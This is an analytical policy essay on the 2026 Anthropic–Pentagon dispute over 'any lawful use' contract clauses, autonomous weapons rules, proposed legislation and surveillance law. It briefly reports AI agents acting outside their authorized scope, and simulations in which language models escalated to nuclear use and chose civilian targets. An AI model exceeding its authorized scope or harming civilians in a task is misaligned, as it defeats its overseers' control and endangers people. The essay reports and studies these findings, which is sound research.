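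Judges also defer to the executive on military matters. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American whom the government had reportedly put on a kill list. The judge held that the father lacked standing and that the targeting decision was largely not for courts to review. A drone strike killed al-Awlaki the following year.

A vendor is in a better position than most plaintiffs because it can sue on its contract, though a judgment may come long after the use it objects to. Anthropic's litigation shows that judges will hear a national security case when the plaintiff has a clear injury, but it concerned the supply-chain-risk designation, not the legality of any particular use of Claude. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticized Lin's decision. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government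 in court, but he agreed with Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review".

### Law that moves and law fixed at signing

A contract can refer to the law at the time the Department uses the system or to the law on the date of signing. A bare "any lawful use" clause most naturally means the former. The permitted uses would then expand if the Department loosened a directive or Congress repealed a statute, and shrink if Congress passed a new prohibition, all without any change to the contract.

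Tying the contract to the law as of a fixed date mostly helps the vendor. A new prohibition still binds the government, because no contract can authorize what a statute forbids. If the government later loosens the rules, the contract still holds it to the old limits. OpenAI says its agreement provides this kind of protection.

But this locks in only the text of the rules. The Office of Legal Counsel could reinterpret an old surveillance statute, and the Department could then claim that the law had not changed. Locking in a directive also locks in its exceptions, so a contract tied to the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 includes the deputy secretary's power to waive the review.

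Statutes can have the same weakness. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026), proposed by Representative Barrett of Michigan in June 2026, would have set a statutory limit on the Department's use of AI. It would have required policies consistent with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", and it took its definition of an autonomous weapon from the same source. The Department could therefore have changed what the statute required by issuing a new directive.

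### The case for leaving the limit to Congress

Congress can hear from generals, engineers and critics, in secret if it has to, and its laws bind every vendor and every later administration until it changes them. Voters can remove its members. None of this is true of a company's usage policy. A company that thinks the law is too permissive can argue for a stricter one, like any citizen or business, and decline to sell to the military in the meantime.

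Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business. He objects to a vendor that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* quotes a 26 February post in which the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called permission for all lawful purposes a "simple, common-sense request".

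This argument is strongest where Congress has decided something, and it had decided very little about the two uses in dispute. In his statement the same day, Amodei wrote that to the extent AI-driven mass surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. Parnell said that the Department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. That was a policy, which the Department could change, as Security Management observed.

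Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He also thought the Department would then never have threatened to compel the company to supply its model.

Congress added reporting requirements on autonomous weapons in three successive versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The fiscal 2024 act required the Department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act required annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act required written notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration.

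Congress has not replaced the directive, which leaves the Department free to act but does not mean Congress approved the use. Defenders of the "any lawful use" clause can fairly say that Congress knew about the directive and chose to monitor it, but legislators might also have settled for reports because they could not agree on a rule.

Timing also makes the advice to ask Congress hard to follow. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and Congress would have needed months or longer to pass a law.

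### The bills of June 2026

Senators responded to the dispute with a group of bills in late spring. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), most of the sponsors were Democrats. Four of the proposals took noticeably different approaches:

- **Kirsten Gillibrand** introduced a bill on 2 June that would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons. The text published by U.S. Congress covers contracts for training, hosting or integrating a model as well as for supplying one, so it would reach platform companies such as Palantir.
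- **Adam Schiff** proposed the *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require accountable individuals for each weapon system it covers. It covers systems that use AI to recommend or prioritize targets, even if a person decides whether to fire.
- **Mark Kelly**, with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force.
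- **Chris Coons and Jack Reed** introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee.

The committee's Republican majority accepted into the draft fiscal 2027 NDAA a text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. Bloomberg Law linked the measure to the Anthropic dispute in its headline, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

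Coons and Reed's bill is more permissive than the word "ban" suggests. It would make it Department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. It also lists three things the Secretary may not use AI or autonomy for, unless another statute allows it.

The first is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The second is monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a warrant, wherever the data came from. That seems to cover purchased phone records, but the prohibition ends with an exception for activities conducted "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If existing law allows the Department to buy and analyze the records, its lawyers could argue that the exception applies. The bill would then leave the question of what is lawful mostly unresolved. The Arms Control Association also found the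 committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

The third prohibition is on lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 already uses this standard but does not clearly define it. To define it, the bill sorts weapons into two levels by the danger to human life if they fail, but these levels do not specify how much a human must decide.

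The Small Wars Journal went further in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026), saying the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive by preventing the removal of humans from the kill chain. This seems too strong. Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst, Kelley Sayler, who reads the existing standard as allowing a weapon to operate autonomously once a human has assessed the situation and deployed it. Putting the standard in a statute would stop the Department from abandoning it, but would not necessarily make it stricter.

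The Coons-Reed bill has more practical force in its procedures. Senior officials would review covered weapons before development and again before fielding, and each review would be valid for three years. The Department's testing office would check performance under realistic conditions. In the committee's version, systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Department would collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records could give inspectors and Congress something to examine, which a vendor's contract has so far not guaranteed. The testing office may struggle with the extra work, since the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

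The bill would let the Secretary exempt an unmonitored weapon from the reviews after finding it safer than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. Such an objection might have no legal force, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot block executive action without passing a law.

### The defense bill's progress

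The House and Senate versions went through these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Action | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | House Armed Services Committee approved its version | 44–12 |
| 10–11 June | Senate Armed Services Committee finished and approved its version | 18–9 |
| 14 July | Senate failed to open debate | 50–46, with 60 needed |
| 22 July | House passed its version, H.R. 8800 | 216–212 |
| 23 July | Senate withdrew the motion to take up its version, S. 4784 | No recorded vote found |

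The House text would require the Department to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year and include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. It gives the Department more discretion than the Senate text. Trump had ordered a revised directive within 90 days, so the Department could have finished its own version well before the House deadline.

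Issues other than AI stopped the Senate bill. MeriTalk reported that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military action against Iran and the bill's overall funding. Kelly voted against the bill in committee, citing its cost, even though it included his provision. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified the same two issues as the main obstacles in November. The AI provision therefore depends on a bargain over much larger matters, as is common for anything Congress puts in the NDAA.

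Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that committee leaders were still working on a compromise. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee. He would be well placed to bring back a provision he helped to write, although Trump could veto it.

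### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the one area where Congress has already put a limit on military AI into law, though a mild one. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear use, but a later administration could drop that commitment.

In the NDAA for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This provision has more legal weight than the posture review because only another statute can repeal it. But Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, with no penalty for violating it and no way for anyone to sue.

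The Senate committee's text would go further and directly prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The prohibition would apply whatever a vendor's contract permitted, and it would exclude that use from every "any lawful use" clause. It would not cover Gillibrand's wider concern, the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

### Public policy by contract

Tillipman argues that procurement is a poor way to settle these questions. A contract binds only its parties, so the rules on surveillance can differ between vendors. The parties usually negotiate in private, and they can change the terms without a hearing or a vote. Altman announced OpenAI's March amendment by posting an internal memo on X. Tillipman finds this an alarming way to write rules on military surveillance, even if the new wording was better.

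The administration is also removing general procurement rules while using individual deals to settle more policy questions. Tillipman argues that more then depends on the contracts, just as the standard protections around them are weakening.

Her criticism applies to the Department as much as to Anthropic. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule also makes public policy through contract terms. Congress did not vote on it, or on the Department's contract templates on "ideological neutrality". It is hard to object when a vendor makes policy by adding a restriction to a contract without also objecting when the government requires its removal.

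A contract has a large advantage as a stopgap because the parties can write it now. OpenAI and the Department changed their surveillance terms within three days of publishing the first version, whereas the Senate had not debated its bill almost six months after the committee approved it. A vendor may also know about failures in its model that legislators have not heard of. The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions probably helped produce the June bills, although the Arms Control Association attributes them more broadly to unease about the administration's AI policies.

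A restriction that fills a gap in the law should ideally end when Congress fills the gap. A vendor could promise to drop its own rule on autonomous weapons once a statute set one, which would answer much of the complaint that it was substituting its judgment for Congress's. Anthropic might not want to make that promise, since Congress could choose a rule it considered dangerous. The Department might refuse it too, because it would still have to accept the restriction until Congress acted. Basumallik and colleagues similarly suggest that detailed rules in legislation expire after one or two years so that Congress has to revisit them.

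## Fully autonomous weapons, the rules and the reliability of the models

Directive 3000.09 contains the Department of Defense's rules on weapons that choose their own targets. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not forbid such weapons. It sorts weapons by how much a person still decides and requires senior officials to approve some of them.

### Which systems count as autonomous

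Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying the particular object or group to attack. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even if a person launched it, chose the search area and set a time limit, as long as nobody picked the individual target.

Some autonomous weapons have a human supervisor. The Phalanx gun on Navy ships can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order from the crew, who can watch the gun and stop it. The directive puts such weapons in a subclass, "operator-supervised", but has no separate class for "fully" autonomous weapons. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. His description fits an unsupervised weapon better than it fits Phalanx,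 though the directive's definition of autonomous weapons covers both.

A missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by a pilot is only semi-autonomous because, although it steers itself, a person selected the target. The person may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank and leaving the missile to find examples is not enough, because a general type of target is not a specific group.

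If a language model reads intelligence reports and suggests ten buildings to strike, and an officer chooses among them, the officer has selected the target. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover the model at all. However, it treats cueing and prioritizing targets as semi-autonomous functions when they are part of a weapon system. It is therefore unclear whether the directive covers a platform like Maven, which handles targeting data but does not fire weapons.

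| System | Who selects the target | Senior review under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised autonomous weapon | The weapon | Required, with an exemption for some non-lethal uses |
| Supervised autonomous weapon | The weapon, while a person can stop it | Required, with exemptions for some defensive and non-lethal uses |
| Homing weapon | A person | Not required |
| Model that recommends targets | A person, from the model's suggestions | Not required, and the directive may not apply |

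An officer who approves every software suggestion within seconds still formally selects the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more modest update.

The directive's definition does not depend on where the model runs. OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, but a model in a data center could pick a target and direct a drone by radio to attack it. If no operator had to approve the choice, the model and drone together would seem to meet the definition.

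### Human judgment, senior review and testing

The directive requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment beforehand, by studying an area and deciding that everything military in it is hostile, and does not have to approve each attack.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Department for leaving the wording ambiguous in its 2023 revision. The Department had diplomatic reasons to keep it. According to CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. A vague standard also suits a policy that covers everything from ship defenses to drones, because the right amount of human involvement differs between them. But two officials can apply the standard to the same weapon and reach opposite answers.

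Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before a weapon enters service, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he would normally have to approve the development of any autonomous weapon built around a language model.

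At the first review, officials check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise break off or request instructions. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the Department has a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it acts in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and a clear way to switch off the weapon's functions, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

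The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and lets the Department decide what level is acceptable.

A weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, mission, surroundings or expected targets differ substantially from what the officials approved. That would be awkward for a weapon that depended on a commercial language model, because Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, and a new model could easily count as a substantial change to the software.

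A language model would also have trouble meeting the requirement for technology that is appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded in Anthropic's lawsuit that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. A black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. The concession concerned sabotage, but the same lack of transparency would make it hard for reviewers to establish why a model had chosen a target.

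The exemptions from senior review are mostly for defense. A supervised weapon needs no senior review if it intercepts sudden or massed attacks on a base or a crewed vessel, or protects deployed drones, provided it selects only equipment as targets. An autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, is also exempt. None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, but the deputy secretary can still waive the review in an emergency.

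The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines, and it binds only the Department. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

### The revision due in September 2026

The update Trump ordered on 5 June was due by 3 September, but no revised version appears to have become public by early December. The Department may have missed the deadline or issued the new text without publishing it.

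The White House memorandum does not clearly call for looser rules. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also gives defense and intelligence officials 120 days to propose standard testing methods. But it tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and officials could easily see a senior review that happens twice as one of those barriers.

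A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to troops and allies. He asked how the Department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgment.

Hegseth has since sped up other reviews. In a memo on 28 September, he told the services to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and not to repeat a safety review unless a material change had created a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. But many automatic counter-drone weapons probably qualify for the directive's defensive exemptions, and the ordinary safety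 and legal reviews are the main check on those that do.

Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. The Department aims to have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's name is a little misleading, because its approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, and a drone that a soldier flies by remote control is unmanned but not autonomous.

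### What the law of armed conflict requires

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever the weapon. Its main rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. It still accepts the basic rules as binding custom, and the Department includes its own version of them in its *Law of War Manual*.

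- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives such as weapons depots. They may not aim at other civilians or civilian property.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

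The Department's manual holds that these duties fall on people, not weapons. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore judge in advance whether its attacks will comply. That may be reasonable for a weapon hunting warships for an hour in an empty stretch of ocean. It is much harder in a city, where a school bus can drive up to a military truck after the commander has made the judgment, and a person or machine must then notice the bus and stop the attack.

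No federal statute, and no treaty binding on the United States, bans fully autonomous weapons. Congress has required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which it would have little reason to do if it had already outlawed them. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of governments and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. Human Rights Watch complained that the directive facilitates the weapons' continued development as long as the Department follows the law and its own processes. The June 2026 bills might change this, but none had passed by early December.

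An "any lawful use" clause would therefore let the Department put a vendor's model in an autonomous weapon even if the vendor objected that the model was not good enough, as long as the weapon had passed the Department's reviews and commanders used it in accordance with the law of armed conflict.

The Department could reply that this objection is unnecessary because using a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already illegal. If Anthropic is right about the technology, the law should prevent the worst uses. That argument is good for a very inaccurate weapon but weaker for one that is right most of the time. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, and an honest mistake is not usually a violation. A model could therefore make many fatal mistakes without anyone breaking the law, particularly if its users had been overconfident about how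 it would perform.

### Anthropic's claim about reliability

Anthropic claimed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and according to the district court, it based this claim on its training and testing of the model. In his public statement, Amodei made the same claim about frontier AI systems in general, so he was not conceding that a competitor's model would do better.

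Amodei did not argue that such weapons are wrong in principle. In the same statement, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, and he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had unsuccessfully entered a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. Its proposal reportedly would have used Claude to turn a commander's intentions into instructions for the drones, while leaving targeting decisions to people.

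Anthropic's main argument to the Department was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei also thought that these weapons needed oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, and his January essay had discussed autonomous weapons in connection with "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A more accurate model would not reduce the danger of a government turning such weapons on its own people.

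A claim about current models should give some indication of when it will stop applying. Amodei's statement gave no error rate or test that would satisfy him, and AI companies have released several generations of models since February. Because he set no threshold, the Department had reason to worry that Anthropic would keep a temporary restriction in place for as long as it liked.

### The Department's replies

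The Department's first answer is that it already has a system for testing whether weapons work. Anthropic knows how Claude behaves in general, but the military can test the complete weapon and knows the sensors, the enemy and the rules of engagement. A model that is unreliable by itself might be acceptable in a weapon that can fire only at radar transmitters inside a small area. Anthropic could not easily judge that from outside the military.

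The quality of that system is open to doubt. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, which is less damning because reviews are meant to find risks.

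The GAO's sample is small and included projects at an early stage. The principles it asked about come from a memo and, unlike the senior reviews, are not binding rules. Its staffing figures are more worrying. The division that teaches the principles had filled 3 of 10 authorized positions by February, and the Department was unlikely to fill the rest. The Department would also be more persuasive in asking vendors to rely on its testing if the administration were not trying to cut the testing office's budget.

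The Department also says it does not intend to use AI this way. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have barely limited what the Department did, and Hegseth objected mostly to the principle of a vendor's veto. The Department could reasonably worry about how a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" would apply to the defensive systems that need autonomy most, because no human can react quickly enough to a volley of missiles. An Anthropic spokesperson said in February that all the company's proposed contract language had allowed missile defense, which would have addressed the most urgent version of this worry.

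Finally, the Department holds that the customer judges whether a product is fit for its purpose. Armies routinely use equipment in ways its makers never planned, and a soldier may sensibly accept an unreliable weapon when the alternative is none. This argument works best when the soldier bears the risk, but civilians near the target bear much of the risk of a misidentification, and they have not agreed to it.

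### How models have done in military simulations and trials

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Across 329 turns, the models assessed their opponents, announced their intentions and then chose actions, which did not have to match the announcements. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

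At least one side used a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model surrendered or made a serious concession, although losing models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied.

Payne's results are a good reason to keep these models away from decisions about nuclear war. The results are much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because the models never had to identify anything. They read text and chose a strategy in what they may well have recognized as a game. Payne also ran only 21 games and did not put human leaders through the same crises for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three that he tested.

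Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to testing targeting decisions. He ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as military decision-makers, and counted how often they chose civilian targets. All three did, at rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama ordered about 3.5 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Gemini.

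Drinkall tested unmodified commercial models. The Department would presumably adapt a model and give it strict rules before using it in this way, and his results don't measure how much that would help. His simulations also took place in text, which made clear when a target was civilian. An autonomous weapon would have to identify targets itself, and it could follow every rule and still kill civilians if it mistook a van for a missile launcher.

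The US Air Force has reported far better results from its own trials. In an experiment called DASH 3, officers and AI software produced plans for the same battle problems. The Air Force said that 97 percent of the best software's plans were viable, against 48 percent of the human plans. The officers took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and the software was up to 90 percent faster. This is serious evidence that AI can help a headquarters, though it comes from an interested party and describes the best of several programs. The software produced options for people to consider and did not control weapons.

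Public data on target recognition are scarce and rather old. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. That software was an image-recognition program, not a language model, and it has probably improved a great deal since. Its lower accuracy in snow illustrates a more lasting problem, which is that a weapon that performs well in tests may do much worse in conditions its developers did not anticipate.

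In 2026, AI agents from leading developers also acted outside their authorized scope on several occasions.

None of this is a direct test of Anthropic's claim. Such a test would put a current model in control of a realistic weapon, with decoys, bad weather and civilians present, and compare its mistakes with those of a trained crew. Neither the Department nor Anthropic has published results from such a test. Anthropic's caution is reasonable on the public evidence, but that evidence does not show how far current models fall short, or whether they would do worse than people in every setting.

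### A small error rate over many objects

A model can be very accurate and still attack the wrong things often, because most of what a weapon sees is not a target. Suppose that an autonomous weapon examines 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. It detects 95 percent of the targets and mistakes 2 percent of the other objects for targets. (These rates are invented for illustration and do not describe any real model.)

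On average, the weapon attacks 47.5 of the 50 targets and 19 (2 percent) of the other 950 objects. So about 29 percent of its attacks are wrong, even though it classifies almost 98 percent of the objects correctly.

In general, if *p* is the share of objects that are lawful targets, *d* the share of targets the weapon detects and *f* the share of other objects it misidentifies, then:

share of attacks that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

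The share of wrong attacks depends heavily on *p*. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same weapon would make 475 correct attacks and 10 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of its attacks would be wrong. With only 5 targets, it would make about 5 correct attacks and 20 wrong ones. A weapon that looks excellent on a test range full of tanks could therefore perform terribly in a town with only a handful of them.

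If a human reviewer checks each object the weapon selects for attack, catches 80 percent of the errors and approves every true target, the 19 wrong attacks fall to 3.8 and the 47.5 correct ones remain. About 7 percent of the attacks are then wrong. To get the same result without the reviewer, engineers would have to cut the weapon's misidentification rate from 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

A human reviewer who spent a minute on each of the roughly 67 objects the weapon flags would need over an hour, and some of the targets would have moved by then. This delay is the military case for autonomy in a fast battle. A fair comparison would also count the errors of a human crew working without the machine, who might miss more targets and make mistakes of their own.

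### Whether the reviewer would catch the errors

People often defer to machines, so a reviewer may not form the independent opinion that the example assumes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

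Experiments have found similar behavior. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to decide whether images showed enemies or civilians, and then whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After each person's first answer, an AI adviser gave random advice. Most people changed their minds when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The participants were students and online volunteers with no military training, and they saw each image only briefly, so trained crews might do better.

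Training seems to help only up to a point. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew more.

Physicians with AI training were still misled by a language model's errors in a small randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The researchers gave 44 physicians six cases with advice from a language model. Half the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their diagnostic scores averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the rest. Diagnosis is quite unlike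 targeting, but the doctors had the expertise to spot the errors and were presumably under less pressure than a soldier would be.

A reviewer who usually defers adds little protection. If the reviewer in the example caught only 20 percent of the errors, about 15 of the 19 wrong attacks would go ahead, or 24 percent of all attacks. A human would still be in the loop, and under the directive the weapon might count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. Anthropic's restriction, as most reports describe it, would not apply either, because a person would have approved every target.

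## Surveillance of Americans and what the law allows

Anthropic's other restriction forbids mass surveillance of Americans, a phrase that no federal statute defines. In ordinary use, it means monitoring or keeping files on large numbers of people without a reason to suspect each of them. "Americans" usually covers everyone in the United States, plus "US persons" abroad, who are mostly citizens and permanent residents.

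The Pentagon has not defended mass surveillance of Americans. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a post on 26 February that the Department had no interest in it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. The Pentagon and Anthropic could both condemn mass surveillance and still disagree about the clause because they meant different things by "mass surveillance".

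Tapping every phone in a city without a warrant is mass surveillance by any definition. It is less clear whether the term applies when an agency buys the location history of those phones and has a model analyze it. Such a history is commercially available information, meaning data about people that anyone can buy. Just Security argues that the official assurances rest on an unstated assumption that this kind of data does not count.

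### The Fourth Amendment and purchased data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search. But not every way of learning about someone counts as a search. In two cases from the 1970s, *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect certain records people share with a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Read broadly, it would cover almost everything a smartphone transmits.

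In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to cell-phone location records. Police had obtained a phone company's records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had used, and the Court held that getting seven days of those records was a search. It stressed that such records cost little to compile, show where people were in the past, and cover everyone with a phone.

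On 29 June 2026 the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a robber had used a warrant to make Google hand over location data for phones near a credit union. The Court held, by six votes to three, that acquiring the data was a search. Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains that the ruling settled two questions *Carpenter* had left open: acquiring location data is a search even if a technology company collected the data, and even if the data covers only a short period.

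Neither case involved a purchase, and before *Chatrie* the Department had already taken the view that *Carpenter* did not apply to purchases. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which supported Anthropic in court, collected the government's arguments in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision that did not address data purchases or national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence suggested that intelligence collection might be a "special need" outside the ordinary warrant rule, and that a company selling data could consent to the sale on its own.

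The common-sense argument for the Department's position is that a hedge fund or a foreign spy agency can buy the same file, so it seems odd to forbid only the US military from looking at it. The usual reply is that a hedge fund cannot arrest anyone. The decision in *Carpenter* was also based largely on how much the records reveal, and a purchased record can reveal as much as one that police demand.

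*Chatrie* makes the Department's position on location data harder to defend, but it did not decide whether buying the data is lawful. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze, 2026) calls it a "relatively limited decision", although Justice Samuel Alito predicted in dissent that it would send "seismic waves" through the law. Until a court rules on such a purchase, the Department's lawyers can continue to treat the practice as lawful.

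### The statutes, and the status of Section 702

Congress has mostly regulated particular ways of getting data. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what phone, email and cloud companies may give the government without a warrant, court order or subpoena. The act does not cover data brokers, whose industry barely existed when Congress passed it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs wiretaps and certain other searches for intelligence purposes, and generally requires an order from a special court to target someone in the United States. After Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting records of nearly every domestic phone call, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, which prohibited domestic bulk collection under FISA. The privacy group EPIC calls data purchases a workaround to that prohibition, and the Department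 maintains that FISA does not cover them.

Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The government also collects the messages Americans send to those foreigners, which officials call "incidental" collection. According to the ACLU and CDT, the program has nearly 300,000 targets and takes in hundreds of millions of communications a year.

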